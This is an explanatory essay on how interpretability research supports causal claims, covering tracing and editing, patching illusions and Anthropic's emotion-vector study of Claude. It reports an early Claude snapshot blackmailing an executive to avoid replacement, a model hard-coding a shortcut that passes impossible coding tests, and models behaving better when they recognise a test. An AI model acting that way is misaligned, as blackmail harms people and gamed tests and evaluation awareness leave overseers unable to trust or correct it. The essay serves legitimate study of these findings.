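Across 1,000 factual statements, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. At that token, restoring the feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention contributions recovered only 1.6.

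Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name. Attention in later layers then carries the information to the end of the prompt.

### Rewriting the fact

To test this conclusion, the team tried to change facts by changing weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats a matrix *W* in the feed-forward part as a lookup table. A list of numbers *k* represents the subject, and multiplying it by *W* gives another list, *v*, which represents what the layer adds about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers search for a new list *v\** that makes the model answer "Paris". They then change the matrix:

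W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1

Multiplying *W′* by *k* now gives exactly *v\**. ROME chooses *u* so that the change disturbs other facts as little as possible.

The researchers tried this on 7,500 false statements and compared it with ordinary further training of one layer.

| GPT-2 XL | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when the prompt is reworded | Still right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
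| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

A ROME edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine did more than make the model repeat that claim. The model also wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it did not describe another physicist as a doctor.

Meng and colleagues also tried edits at different layers and tokens. On average, edits in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name carried over best to reworded prompts. Tracing had found the largest effects close to the same place. They wrote that they had an understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

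### One fact at a time

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing and editing also agreed for individual facts, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, which the standard methods edit, but edits to those layers still worked.

At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation should have been clearly positive. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success across the nine layers tested, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

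The two teams' results are compatible because Meng and colleagues compared averages. A café may sell most of its coffee and most of its pastries at ten in the morning, but to different people. Similarly, tracing effects and editing success can both be high in the middle layers on average, even if tracing a given fact does not help with editing it.

The missing correlation is less striking given that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left few failures for tracing to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly how much worse edits to the last layer did. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation, and it helped most in an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as tracing.

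Hase and colleagues concluded that the two methods test different things. Tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact during a run, and editing shows where a change can replace that information. They suggested that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact, which makes the success of edits in several layers less surprising.

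The mistake was to assume that the best place to change a fact is where tracing finds its largest effect. Hase and colleagues call this assumption reasonable. It need not come from how people think about brains, since a mechanic might assume the same about an engine. The episode is therefore evidence that specialists can overinterpret a causal result, but not that carry-over from brain findings leads them to do so.

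### How an edit could work in the wrong place

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offered an explanation based on patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run. Researchers can patch a whole component or only one direction within it, and patching only one direction can change a model's answer through a route the model does not normally use.

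A toy network shows how. It has three internal units and should copy its input *x*. The first and third units equal *x*, and the second is always 0. The output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x

The first unit tracks the input perfectly but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is never active, so only the third affects it.

With an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The researcher seems to have found where the network represents its input, but neither of the first two units affects the output in normal use.

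Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small version of GPT-2. They used unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, so that the model should supply the other. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to someone, the model should supply "Mary". Patching one direction in a feed-forward part reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the portion of that direction that could not affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole feed-forward part did not reduce the preference at all.

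The same tests gave a different result for a direction in the residual stream, which carries activations between layers. Patching that direction reversed the model's preference on average, and removing the portion that the relevant attention heads could not read barely changed this effect. So researchers can distinguish a pathway the model normally uses from one that only the patch activates.

The researchers also showed that ROME edits are roughly equivalent to changes along a single direction. An edit could therefore open an unused route in many layers, whether or not those layers store the fact. This would explain what Hase and colleagues found.

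Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this explanation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that the geometry is common but object to calling it an illusion. They argue that the proposed test would count even the toy network's third unit as illusory, though that unit alone determines the output. The patch in the feed-forward part changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one component with a partial effect can still matter.

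### Does the location matter at all?

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the reverse inference, that a successful edit to part of a model shows the edited behavior is located there. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then steered those heads to make its answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this simple steering worked much better on the chosen heads than on random ones.

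The researchers then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing 16 random heads now worked about as well as editing the chosen ones or training across all the heads. They then tested 24 random heads one at a time. For five of these, editing that head alone was just as effective, although probes had found little information about truthfulness there.

The first comparison seemed to show that the chosen heads were special, but that result depended on a weak editing method. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, and they may still hold different information. Even so, an edit that makes a model truthful is little evidence that the model stores truthfulness in the edited place.

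Other researchers have found that the location of an edit matters when they target something more specific than an effect on the answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) separated the layers that look up a fact, such as an athlete's sport, from the parts that turn it into an answer. Causal tracing tends to favour the parts that produce the answer, so an edit there may leave the fact intact. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on half of the edited facts. For the sports facts, they found those layers by checking where probes became much more accurate. In this case, a correlation combined with a theory of how the model works led to a more useful place to edit than causal tracing did.

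In a more controlled test, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, decided in advance where models would store details of invented people, such as their email addresses. During training, the details of each group of people could change only that group's own 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers then applied three methods for removing information and scored how well each targeted the right weights, where 0.5 means it changed them no more than others and 1 means perfect targeting. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three scored 0.515, although it was very good at stopping the model from giving the addresses.

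When the researchers specified which weights a simple removal method should change, it scored 0.915, and fewer of the addresses came back after further training on other people's details. This suggests knowing the true location can help, at least when the location is well defined. But the researchers had scattered the chosen weights at random, so a method that selects whole layers could not have found them exactly. Ordinary training may also spread a fact more widely.

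Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, as in *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) and *Moir* (2026). That may work well enough if the chosen layers suit most facts, but a large average tracing effect does not show that they do. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) instead tried edits at different layers and picked the ones that worked best. Those layers overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly.

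Tracing may not locate even a single fact consistently. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. This is only one example, but it suggests that the traced layer can reflect the sentence as well as the fact. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) distinguishes a component that is causally involved in recalling something from one where an edit can change what the model has stored, and much of this research supports that distinction.

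### Why brains are harder to test

Scientists also intervene on human brains, but with much less control. Strokes and injuries show what people lose when part of the brain stops working, but researchers do not choose where the damage occurs and rarely have measurements from before it. Electrical or magnetic stimulation lets them choose a location but affects many cells at once, and drugs reach much of the brain. Scans of healthy people disturb the brain less, but common methods measure blood flow or the size of a region rather than the activity of each cell.

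Repeating a test on a person is also difficult, because they remember the question and nobody can return their brain to its earlier state. The researchers who scanned 13 men with xenomelia could not enlarge the brain area in question to see whether the desire for amputation faded.

A researcher with access to a network's weights can copy the network, run the same prompt thousands of times, record every activation, and change one number while leaving the rest of the input and weights alone. If the change damages the copy, they can discard it. Causal tracing depends on this control, because it compares runs that differ only in the added noise and the restored activation.

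Outsiders cannot alter a commercial chatbot's activations if the company keeps its weights private, so they must rely on the company's experiments or use other models. Interventions take little effort, so researchers can easily try many and report the one that works. Wang and Veitch's optimised edits show how misleading that could be, because searching hard enough can turn up a successful edit almost anywhere.

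### Which way causes run in a network

Unlike a brain scan, a reading from a language model comes with a known order of computation, which settles part of the question of direction. For most chatbots, Meng and colleagues' description of GPT-2 gives the general form:

hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + mᵢ(l)

The activation *h* for token *i* after layer *l* equals its value after the previous layer, plus the contributions of attention (*a*) and the feed-forward part (*m*). Both are computed from earlier layers, and attention uses only that token and the ones before it. The model computes its next word from the final layer, and the equation has no term through which that word could affect the activations that produced it.

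If a feature is measured just before a chatbot's first word, the flattery that follows cannot have caused it. But the prompt may have produced both the feature and the flattery, and the feature may have no effect on the flattery.

A feature could realistically be an idle by-product. In the small GPT-2 that Makelov and colleagues studied, each feed-forward part has 3,072 internal activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the activation space have no effect on the output. A probe could find a feature in those dimensions that predicts flattery very well, even though no later layer can use it.

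The output can affect activations once the model processes its own words as input. In ordinary models, a new word affects only the activations for tokens that come after it, so the activations for the user's question don't change. Masked diffusion models, which Park and Jo studied, start with blank positions and fill them in over several steps, and every position can draw on every other. A word already filled in can therefore change the activations for the user's question, even though the question comes earlier in the text. In such a model, a feature measured on the question halfway through a reply might be an effect of the reply.

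Behavior can also shape features more slowly, through training. If people reward flattering replies, training adjusts the weights that produced them, and a feature for flattery may develop as a result, much as practice may have changed the pianists' brains. That feature could then cause flattery when someone uses the finished model. A report on which causes which should state whether it covers a single word, a whole conversation or the model's training.

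### What an intervention leaves open

Suppose either of two features is enough to make a model flatter users, and both are normally active when it does. If researchers switch one on when both are off (steering), the model starts to flatter users. If they remove one when both are on (ablation), the model keeps flattering them. Steering shows that the feature is sufficient in those conditions, and ablation shows that it is not necessary. Someone who saw only the steering result might expect removing the feature to stop the flattery, and someone who saw only the ablation result might conclude that the feature does nothing.

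Joshi and colleagues, in their paper on causality and interpretability, warn against treating a component as *the* mechanism for a behaviour just because it is sufficient to produce it. They support testing in both directions, by restoring information to a damaged run and by removing it from a normal one. Meng and colleagues mainly restored information, but they also froze the feed-forward parts in their damaged state. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then lost its effect, which is better evidence that the feed-forward parts are necessary than restoration alone.

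Backup components make ablation harder to interpret. Earlier research cited by Makelov and colleagues found components that are normally inactive but take over when researchers remove another part. An ablation can therefore leave the output unchanged even though the model was using the removed part. Brains can also compensate for damage, but often over weeks or months, while a network can do it within a single run.

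An intervention can also push activations to values that never occur in normal use. In the toy network, the patch set the second unit to 2, although it is 0 for every real input. Steering carries a similar risk when researchers add a feature much more strongly than any prompt would activate it. The change does cause the model's response, but that response may not show what the feature does in an ordinary conversation. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking how strongly the feature activates on normal prompts and steering within that range.

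The result of even a careful intervention can fit several explanations. A direction that makes a model more polite when researchers add it might represent politeness, formality or a mixture of the two. Testing it on text that is formal but rude would help distinguish these possibilities. Similar questions arise when researchers steer emotion features or suppress features linked to recognising a test.

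### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues use a ladder of causal claims, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to sort out what each kind of evidence supports. The lowest rung covers associations, the next covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. They treat the claim that a mechanism is the only one as a separate requirement. Applied to flattery, the scheme looks like this:

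| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is active when the model flatters | Probe readings from many replies | Whether the feature affects the replies |
| Adding the feature makes the model flatter more | Steering, compared with unchanged runs | Whether the feature does this in normal use |
| This reply would not have flattered without the feature | The same prompt without the feature, and an account of what else stays fixed | Whether the same is true of other prompts |
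| This is the model's flattery mechanism | Tests that rule out other features and routes | Whether the result holds in new situations |

For the third row, a researcher can run the prompt again without the feature, but removing the feature also changes everything the later layers compute from it and may activate a backup. The researcher has to decide whether those later changes count as part of the feature's effect. Joshi and colleagues consider it an open question when researchers can use such a rerun to answer the counterfactual question.

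A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, a paper might report an intervention but say that a component "encodes" a concept or that researchers had found "the" circuit. The figure depends on how the team interpreted such verbs, and they note that some may just be customary in the field. Still, the result suggests that readers often meet causal wording before they have a chance to overinterpret anything themselves.

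### The case for causal language

Researchers can still use the word "cause". If they change only one thing in a network and its behaviour changes, the change caused the difference. They usually have better grounds for saying so than a scientist comparing people's brain scans, because they can keep the prompt and the other weights the same. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the narrowest technical meaning of "mechanistic" requires a causal account.

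The critics' results support this as well. Hase and colleagues found that edits reliably changed the model's answers, and Wang and Veitch found that altering a single attention head could make a model more truthful. They questioned the further claim that these places store the fact or are uniquely responsible for the behaviour. But a cause does not have to be the only possible one, just as a match can cause a fire even if a lighter would also have started it.

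Some researchers go further and argue that an intervention is good enough if it works on well-chosen practical tests, whether or not it reveals the model's own mechanism. That standard is sensible for someone who only needs to reduce flattery in a particular product. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one test may not carry over, citing edits that fail when the prompt is reworded and steering that becomes unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Knowing why an intervention works can help predict such failures.

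Steering shows that adding the flattery feature makes the model flatter users. To show that the feature causes the model's everyday flattery, researchers would also need to find it active in ordinary conversations and show that removing it there reduces the flattery. If another part of the network compensates for the removal and hides its effect, they could instead trace how later layers use the feature during a normal run.

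## The "desperate" pattern in Claude: correlation, steering and retelling

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of 171 emotion concepts in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Probes showed that a pattern the researchers associate with desperation was active when the model blackmailed an executive in a fictional company, and steering the model by adding that pattern made blackmail more common. Most of the press and expert accounts compared here distinguish between those two results. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, however, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust also described the pattern as guiding the model in an example where Anthropic had reported only a probe reading.

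### From stories to vectors

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and asked Claude to write short stories in which characters experience each one. Claude wrote 12 stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in total, according to Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which repeated the procedure on a Google model. Claude was instructed never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym.

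The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear. They subtracted the average for all 171 emotions from the average for each one, a difference of averages like the one the Anthropic team took for flattery.

Activations also vary in conversations with no emotional content. The researchers identified the main directions that account for half of this variation and removed them from each vector. The remaining "desperate" vector represents whatever sets Claude's stories about desperation apart from its stories about other emotions. Anthropic stresses that this does not show whether the model feels anything.

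In a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages linked to its emotion, so the labels are reasonable. But a probe can pick out emotional passages even if the model hasn't inferred how anyone feels. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, which give every word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Each story was represented by the average of its words' lists, ignoring word order. Another model had written the stories, which covered 12 emotions, under the same rule against naming the emotion. Even this crude method ranked a story about the right emotion above a story about a different one roughly 84% to 88% of the time. The test concerns only what a probe can detect, so it doesn't challenge the steering results.

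Another of Anthropic's checks is harder to explain by word associations. The researchers gave the model messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and changed only the dose, which ranged from 500 to 16,000 milligrams according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. As the dose rose, readings taken just before the model replied showed more activity in the "afraid" vector and less in the "calm" vector. Because the researchers set the dose, they can say that it caused the change in the readings. This does not show that the "afraid" vector affected the advice the user got.

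### Reading and steering the same preferences

The study's preference test is unusual because it lets us compare a large set of correlations with the results of steering. The researchers wrote 64 tasks, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping someone cheat elderly people out of their savings. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks and calculated a preference score for each task. The score correlated at 0.71 with the reading for "blissful" and at −0.74 with the reading for "hostile".

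Those correlations could arise even if the vectors had no effect on the model's choices. For example, a request to defraud pensioners could activate the "hostile" vector because it describes a hostile act, while training against harmful tasks separately lowers the model's preference for it. To test for an effect, the researchers added vectors to the activations while the model read a task. Adding "blissful" raised preference scores by 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303.

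They did this for 35 vectors, and the steering effects agreed closely with the original correlations (r = 0.85). A reader who had seen only the correlations and guessed that the vectors affected preferences would have been right, and the correlations would have helped them predict which vectors had the largest effects. So reading a feature as a cause is not always a mistake.

The agreement is weaker evidence than 35 independent successes would be, because the vectors overlap. Hollowell reports that in Anthropic's study, a single dimension running roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions accounted for about 27% of the variation among the 171 vectors. If vectors for pleasant emotions generally raise preferences and those for unpleasant emotions generally lower them, that alone could produce much of the 0.85.

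The figure also doesn't show how much the model's ordinary preferences depend on the vectors. Suppose a model gives a task 900 points if its training marked the task as acceptable and another 100 if the "blissful" vector is active. If acceptable tasks nearly always activate "blissful", its activation will predict the score very well, and steering with it will change the score. Yet removing the vector would lower an acceptable task's score only from 1,000 to 900. To find out whether Claude works this way, researchers would have to remove the vectors while it chooses between tasks and measure how much its preferences weaken.

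### Blackmail

In the blackmail scenario, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace Alex, and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of scenarios like this one. Anthropic says the released model rarely does so.

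The "desperate" vector first became active while the model was reading other people's emails, including one in which the executive begs a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again as the model wrote its response, and spiked when the model reasoned that "only 7 minutes remain" and chose blackmail. When the model went back to ordinary emails, the vector's activation returned to normal.

This sequence alone doesn't show what effect the vector had. The deadline could have produced both the reading and the blackmail, and the model's own words could have raised the reading.

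Steering partly answers whether the "desperate" pattern affects blackmail. Adding "desperate" raised the blackmail rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. These opposite effects make it unlikely that the model simply behaves worse whenever someone disturbs its activations. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report that the rate rose from 22% to 72% with steering in one direction and fell to 0% in the other. They describe the researchers as strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together, whereas Anthropic's summary describes steering with each vector. The two accounts therefore leave unclear how much of the rise to 72% came from "desperate" alone.

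Whichever vector produced it, an increase of 50 percentage points is large, and it justifies saying that these vectors can make that snapshot more likely to blackmail someone. It doesn't establish that desperation caused the original 22% blackmail rate. Adding "calm" is different from removing "desperate" and could reduce blackmail whatever caused it, just as a sedative may stop someone shouting whether or not fear made them shout. Even subtracting "desperate" could push the activations below their usual level instead of just cancelling the vector's effect. A closer test would repeat the runs that ended in blackmail with the "desperate" vector held at its level in uneventful office emails, and count how many still ended in blackmail.

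Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, which Anthropic compares to removing the model's hesitation. Moderate steering toward "anger" increased it too, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Whether anger makes the model blackmail people therefore depends on the steering strength, and a news story that reported only one strength could give either impression.

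Anthropic also suggests using readings of desperation or panic as an early warning that a model is about to misbehave. A reading can be a useful warning without measuring a cause, just as a barometer can warn of a storm without measuring what causes it. But the vector also responds to other people's desperation, which could produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 conversations are about to end in misconduct, and the alarm goes off in 9 of them. If a desperate customer or fictional character also sets it off in 2% of the rest, there will be about 200 false alarms, and only around 4% of all alarms will be correct. An evaluator who took each alarm to mean "the model is desperate" would usually be wrong.

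### Cheating on impossible coding tasks

The researchers also gave the model programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. One required a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model wrote a correct solution, but it was too slow. The model then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would not work in general.

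The "desperate" reading was low at first, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. Steering with "desperate" again made cheating more common, and steering with "calm" made it less common.

Causes may run in both directions here. Failed tests appear in the text the model reads, so they can raise the "desperate" vector's activation. Higher activation can make the model more likely to take a shortcut, and a passed test can then lower the activation. Steering tests only whether the vector affects the use of shortcuts. To test whether failure affects the vector, researchers could show the model the same code with either a "passed" or a "failed" message and compare the activations.

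When the researchers weakened "calm", the model's writing had outbursts in capital letters as it cheated. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but in some runs the written reasoning was orderly and showed no sign of emotion. Someone who read only that reasoning would have missed the influence. This is a good argument for looking inside the model, but it depends on the steering. If the researchers had only found a high "desperate" reading alongside unemotional prose, they could equally have concluded that the probe was faulty.

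### Emotion vectors in other models

Later studies have tested some of these findings in other models, and the ones that made headlines are not the ones that replicated best. Hollowell used a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B without the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. As in Claude, the main dimension among the vectors correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude). The correlation with intensity ratings was about as strong as in Claude, but it appeared only in later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

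Hollowell did not study steering or the behaviour of assistants. A headline saying that researchers had "confirmed Claude's emotion vectors in another model" would be accurate about how the vectors relate to each other, but a reader could easily think the blackmail result had been confirmed too.

Hollowell also gives reason to be cautious about the highlighted text that often illustrates such findings, because the brightest word in a passage is a poor guide to what activated the vector. The highlighted passages were usually emotional, but at least 52% of the vectors had their highest readings on tokens that do not express a concept. When a document contained the name of the emotion, the highest reading fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

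Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, intervened on three models that process both images and text. They made vectors for six emotions and added them while the models processed photographs of faces. In one model, this raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average, equivalent to multiplying its probability by about 140, and made the other five emotions less likely. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Steering changed the model's answer about the emotion for 47% of the faces but its answer about the person's gender for only 2%, so it did not simply disrupt the model's answers in general.

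They also removed the emotion vectors, which made the models much worse at recognising emotions than removing a random set of directions of the same size did. Together, the two interventions are good evidence that the models normally use these directions to recognise emotions in faces. We would want the same kind of evidence for blackmail, but recognising fear in a photograph is a very different task from acting on a threat.

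*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering a model by moving its activations along a line between joy and anger. Three raters, who did not know which way the researchers had steered, all agreed that the tone shifted as intended. Text steered towards joy stayed fluent, but text steered towards anger broke down into garbled swearing. The researchers conclude that such directions are actively involved in how the model generates emotion. The joyful text supports this better than the angry text, because a model that can no longer write sentences is probably far from its normal state.

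### The low token budget

Anthropic's summary puts the tested results alongside several examples that give only a measurement of a vector's activation. The difference is easy to miss because both involve the same vectors and similar descriptions.

| Example | What the researchers changed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol doses | The dose in the message | The dose affects the "afraid" reading |
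| Choices between tasks | Emotion vectors | The vectors can change preferences |
| Blackmail | "Desperate", "calm" and others | The vectors can change the blackmail rate in an early snapshot |
| Impossible coding tasks | "Desperate" and "calm" | The vectors can change how often the model cheats |
| Missing attachment | Nothing reported | "Surprised" is active when the model finds no document |
| Low token budget | Nothing reported | "Desperate" is active when the model registers that it is running short |

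The last example comes from a long coding session with a limited token allowance. Anthropic writes only that the "desperate" vector activates when Claude notices how fast it is using the allowance. Rust adds in her essay that the model then reasoned, "I need to be efficient", and carried on with the remaining tasks. She concludes that the pattern "adaptively guided Claude's behavior toward a beneficial outcome".

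That may be true, but the model's text already mentioned the shrinking allowance, and a model trained to finish tasks could respond to that directly by being efficient, whether or not the vector was active. The vector reading could then be a by-product of the same text.

The steering results make it more plausible that the "desperate" pattern affected the coding session, but they give only limited support to Rust's claim that it helped. In the tests, adding the pattern led to more cheating and blackmail, which would suggest that it made the model more likely to cut corners in the coding session. Both effects could be real, since the same pressure can make a person work faster or cheat, but the tests with "desperate" are evidence only for the harmful one.

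Anthropic could check whether the "desperate" pattern guided the model's decision to be efficient by rerunning the session from just before the model mentioned its allowance, with the "desperate" vector held at a normal level. If the model still decided to be efficient about as often, the pattern probably did not guide that decision.

### How other accounts handled the causal claims

Rust's essay is careful in other respects. She considers whether the emotion patterns are trivial by-products of training on human text, and rejects the idea because artificially activating "desperate" made the model cheat more often. This is the right evidence for that conclusion. But the claim about the token budget comes earlier, so her readers see it before they learn of any intervention.

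The other accounts below are a handful found in a search, so they cannot show how often journalists or experts make this kind of mistake. Mark Tarre covered the study for a marketing technology site in *Anthropic finds emotion patterns shape Claude's behaviour* (2026). PCWorld, a consumer magazine, ran *Anthropic says pressure can push Claude into cheating and blackmail* (2026). The study also has an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents and hazards, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026).

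| Account | How it supports its causal claims |
|---|---|
| The Decoder | Cites steering for blackmail and cheating, and describes the Tylenol and other examples as activations |
| Tarre | Cites steering for preferences, blackmail and cheating |
| The Transmitter | Cites steering for cheating but not for blackmail, and none exists for the token budget |
| PCWorld | Names pressure as the cause in its headline |
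| OECD | Links internal states to blackmail, deception and cheating without mentioning steering |

Even a short news story can distinguish correlation from steering, as those by Tarre and The Decoder do. Both report that the "desperate" vector became more active during the blackmail scenario, then separately report what happened when the researchers changed it. Tarre also mentions that the vector first responded to other characters' emails, which gives readers a reason not to treat it as a measure of the model's own state.

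PCWorld's headline presents the situation, rather than the network, as the cause. The article opens with a student who is running out of time in an algebra exam and is tempted to copy from a neighbour. This explanation is plausible, but steering does not test it, because adding a vector changes the activations while the pressure stays the same. To show that pressure leads to cheating, researchers would need to vary the deadline or the number of failures. Still, the headline shows that coverage of a study of a model's internals need not lead readers to see the internals as the main cause.

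The OECD entry gives the least information about the evidence. It describes "emotion-like internal states that influence its behavior, leading to unethical actions", and attributes them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without mentioning that the blackmail tests used an unreleased snapshot. The causal claim has support, but readers couldn't tell that from the entry. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated, so it is not evidence of how a person read the study. It could still influence people who use the database to learn about AI risks.

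Anthropic's own language is also strongly causal. In its summary, the company calls the vectors "functional" and describes desperation patterns that "can drive the model to take unethical actions". A journalist who repeats this may only be passing on the study's conclusion. Claims like Rust's are therefore the most informative about how people read features, because they go beyond what the company wrote about a particular example.

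### Experts who accept the effect but dispute the emotion

Researchers who study brains and emotions do not all read the findings in the same way. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, by Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, first describes how the vectors "correlate with the intensity of that emotion" in the text. It then treats their causal effect as a separate question, which the Anthropic team answered by increasing or decreasing the activations. Familiarity with brain research evidently doesn't make people confuse correlation with causation, and it may help them distinguish the two.

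The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that changing the vectors changed the model's behaviour but doubt that the vectors are functional emotions. One of their arguments draws on a meta-analysis by Kristen Lindquist and colleagues, which found that categories such as fear and anger do not consistently match activity in distinct brain regions. In people, the same emotion can go with different patterns of brain activity on different occasions. Goldenberg and Gross therefore think a vector that represents fear in the same way every time looks more like knowledge of the concept of fear than like fear itself.

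Claude's "desperate" vector may seem natural to someone who imagines that each emotion has its own spot in the brain, but suspiciously neat to someone who knows the research on emotion in the brain.

Goldenberg and Gross also argue that human emotions reorganise how a person thinks, for instance by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions, whereas a network's structure is the same on every run. But attention can vary within a fixed structure, because the activations in a model like Claude determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Adding the "desperate" pattern could therefore change which parts of an email affect the reply, and researchers could measure this. Even if Goldenberg and Gross are right, the steering results still hold, because a concept of desperation can affect behaviour without being an emotion.

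### An innocent explanation for going too far

Rust knew that adding the "desperate" pattern had changed the model's behaviour in one setting, and she may have assumed that it also did so in the case of the token budget. Her claim need not come from anything specific to how people think about brains, because people often reason this way about other things. Someone who has seen a loose wire make a lamp flicker will suspect the wire the next time the lamp flickers, without testing it again.

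The assumption is more reasonable the more alike the two cases are. The token-budget example and the cheating tests both involve programming and use the same vector and model family. They differ in whether the task was possible, in what the model did next and perhaps in how strongly the vector was active. That strength mattered a great deal for "anger". The similarities are some evidence that the pattern played a part in the coding session, but they don't establish it. It would have been fair to say that the pattern may have contributed.

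A less flattering version of this explanation is that once people accept that a pattern has causal power, they may stop looking for other reasons why it was active. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with scatter plots. Participants suggested hidden third variables less often when a plot fitted what they already believed.

An experiment could separate this from carry-over. All participants would read the token-budget example, but some would first learn that steering with "desperate" had increased cheating, others that it had made no difference, and the rest would learn nothing about steering. They would then estimate how likely the model would have been to become efficient without the pattern. If only those told that steering had increased cheating treated the pattern as a cause, they would be extending a tested result. If people told nothing about steering did so just as often, there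 would have to be another explanation, possibly carry-over.

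## Evaluators reading signs that a model knows it is being tested

Safety evaluators sometimes have to judge whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. In 2025, Anthropic researchers testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 suppressed internal patterns linked to fake or fictional situations, and misconduct rose from 0% to as much as 8–9% of test scenarios. Suppressing random patterns produced no misconduct. In some tests of later models, the company's evaluators have drawn conclusions from internal patterns without also reporting a suppression experiment.

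### A perfect score that needed explaining

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on how they tested it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt the model to do something wrong. In one, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been leaking the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan may soon uncover this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

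Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. But in more than 80% of them, it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Training might have made the model better behaved, or just better at spotting tests.

The researchers compared the final model with an earlier snapshot. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, and ranked the features by how much more active they had become on the test scenarios. They picked out four, which they labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The last is active on discussions of AI safety and the websites that host them.

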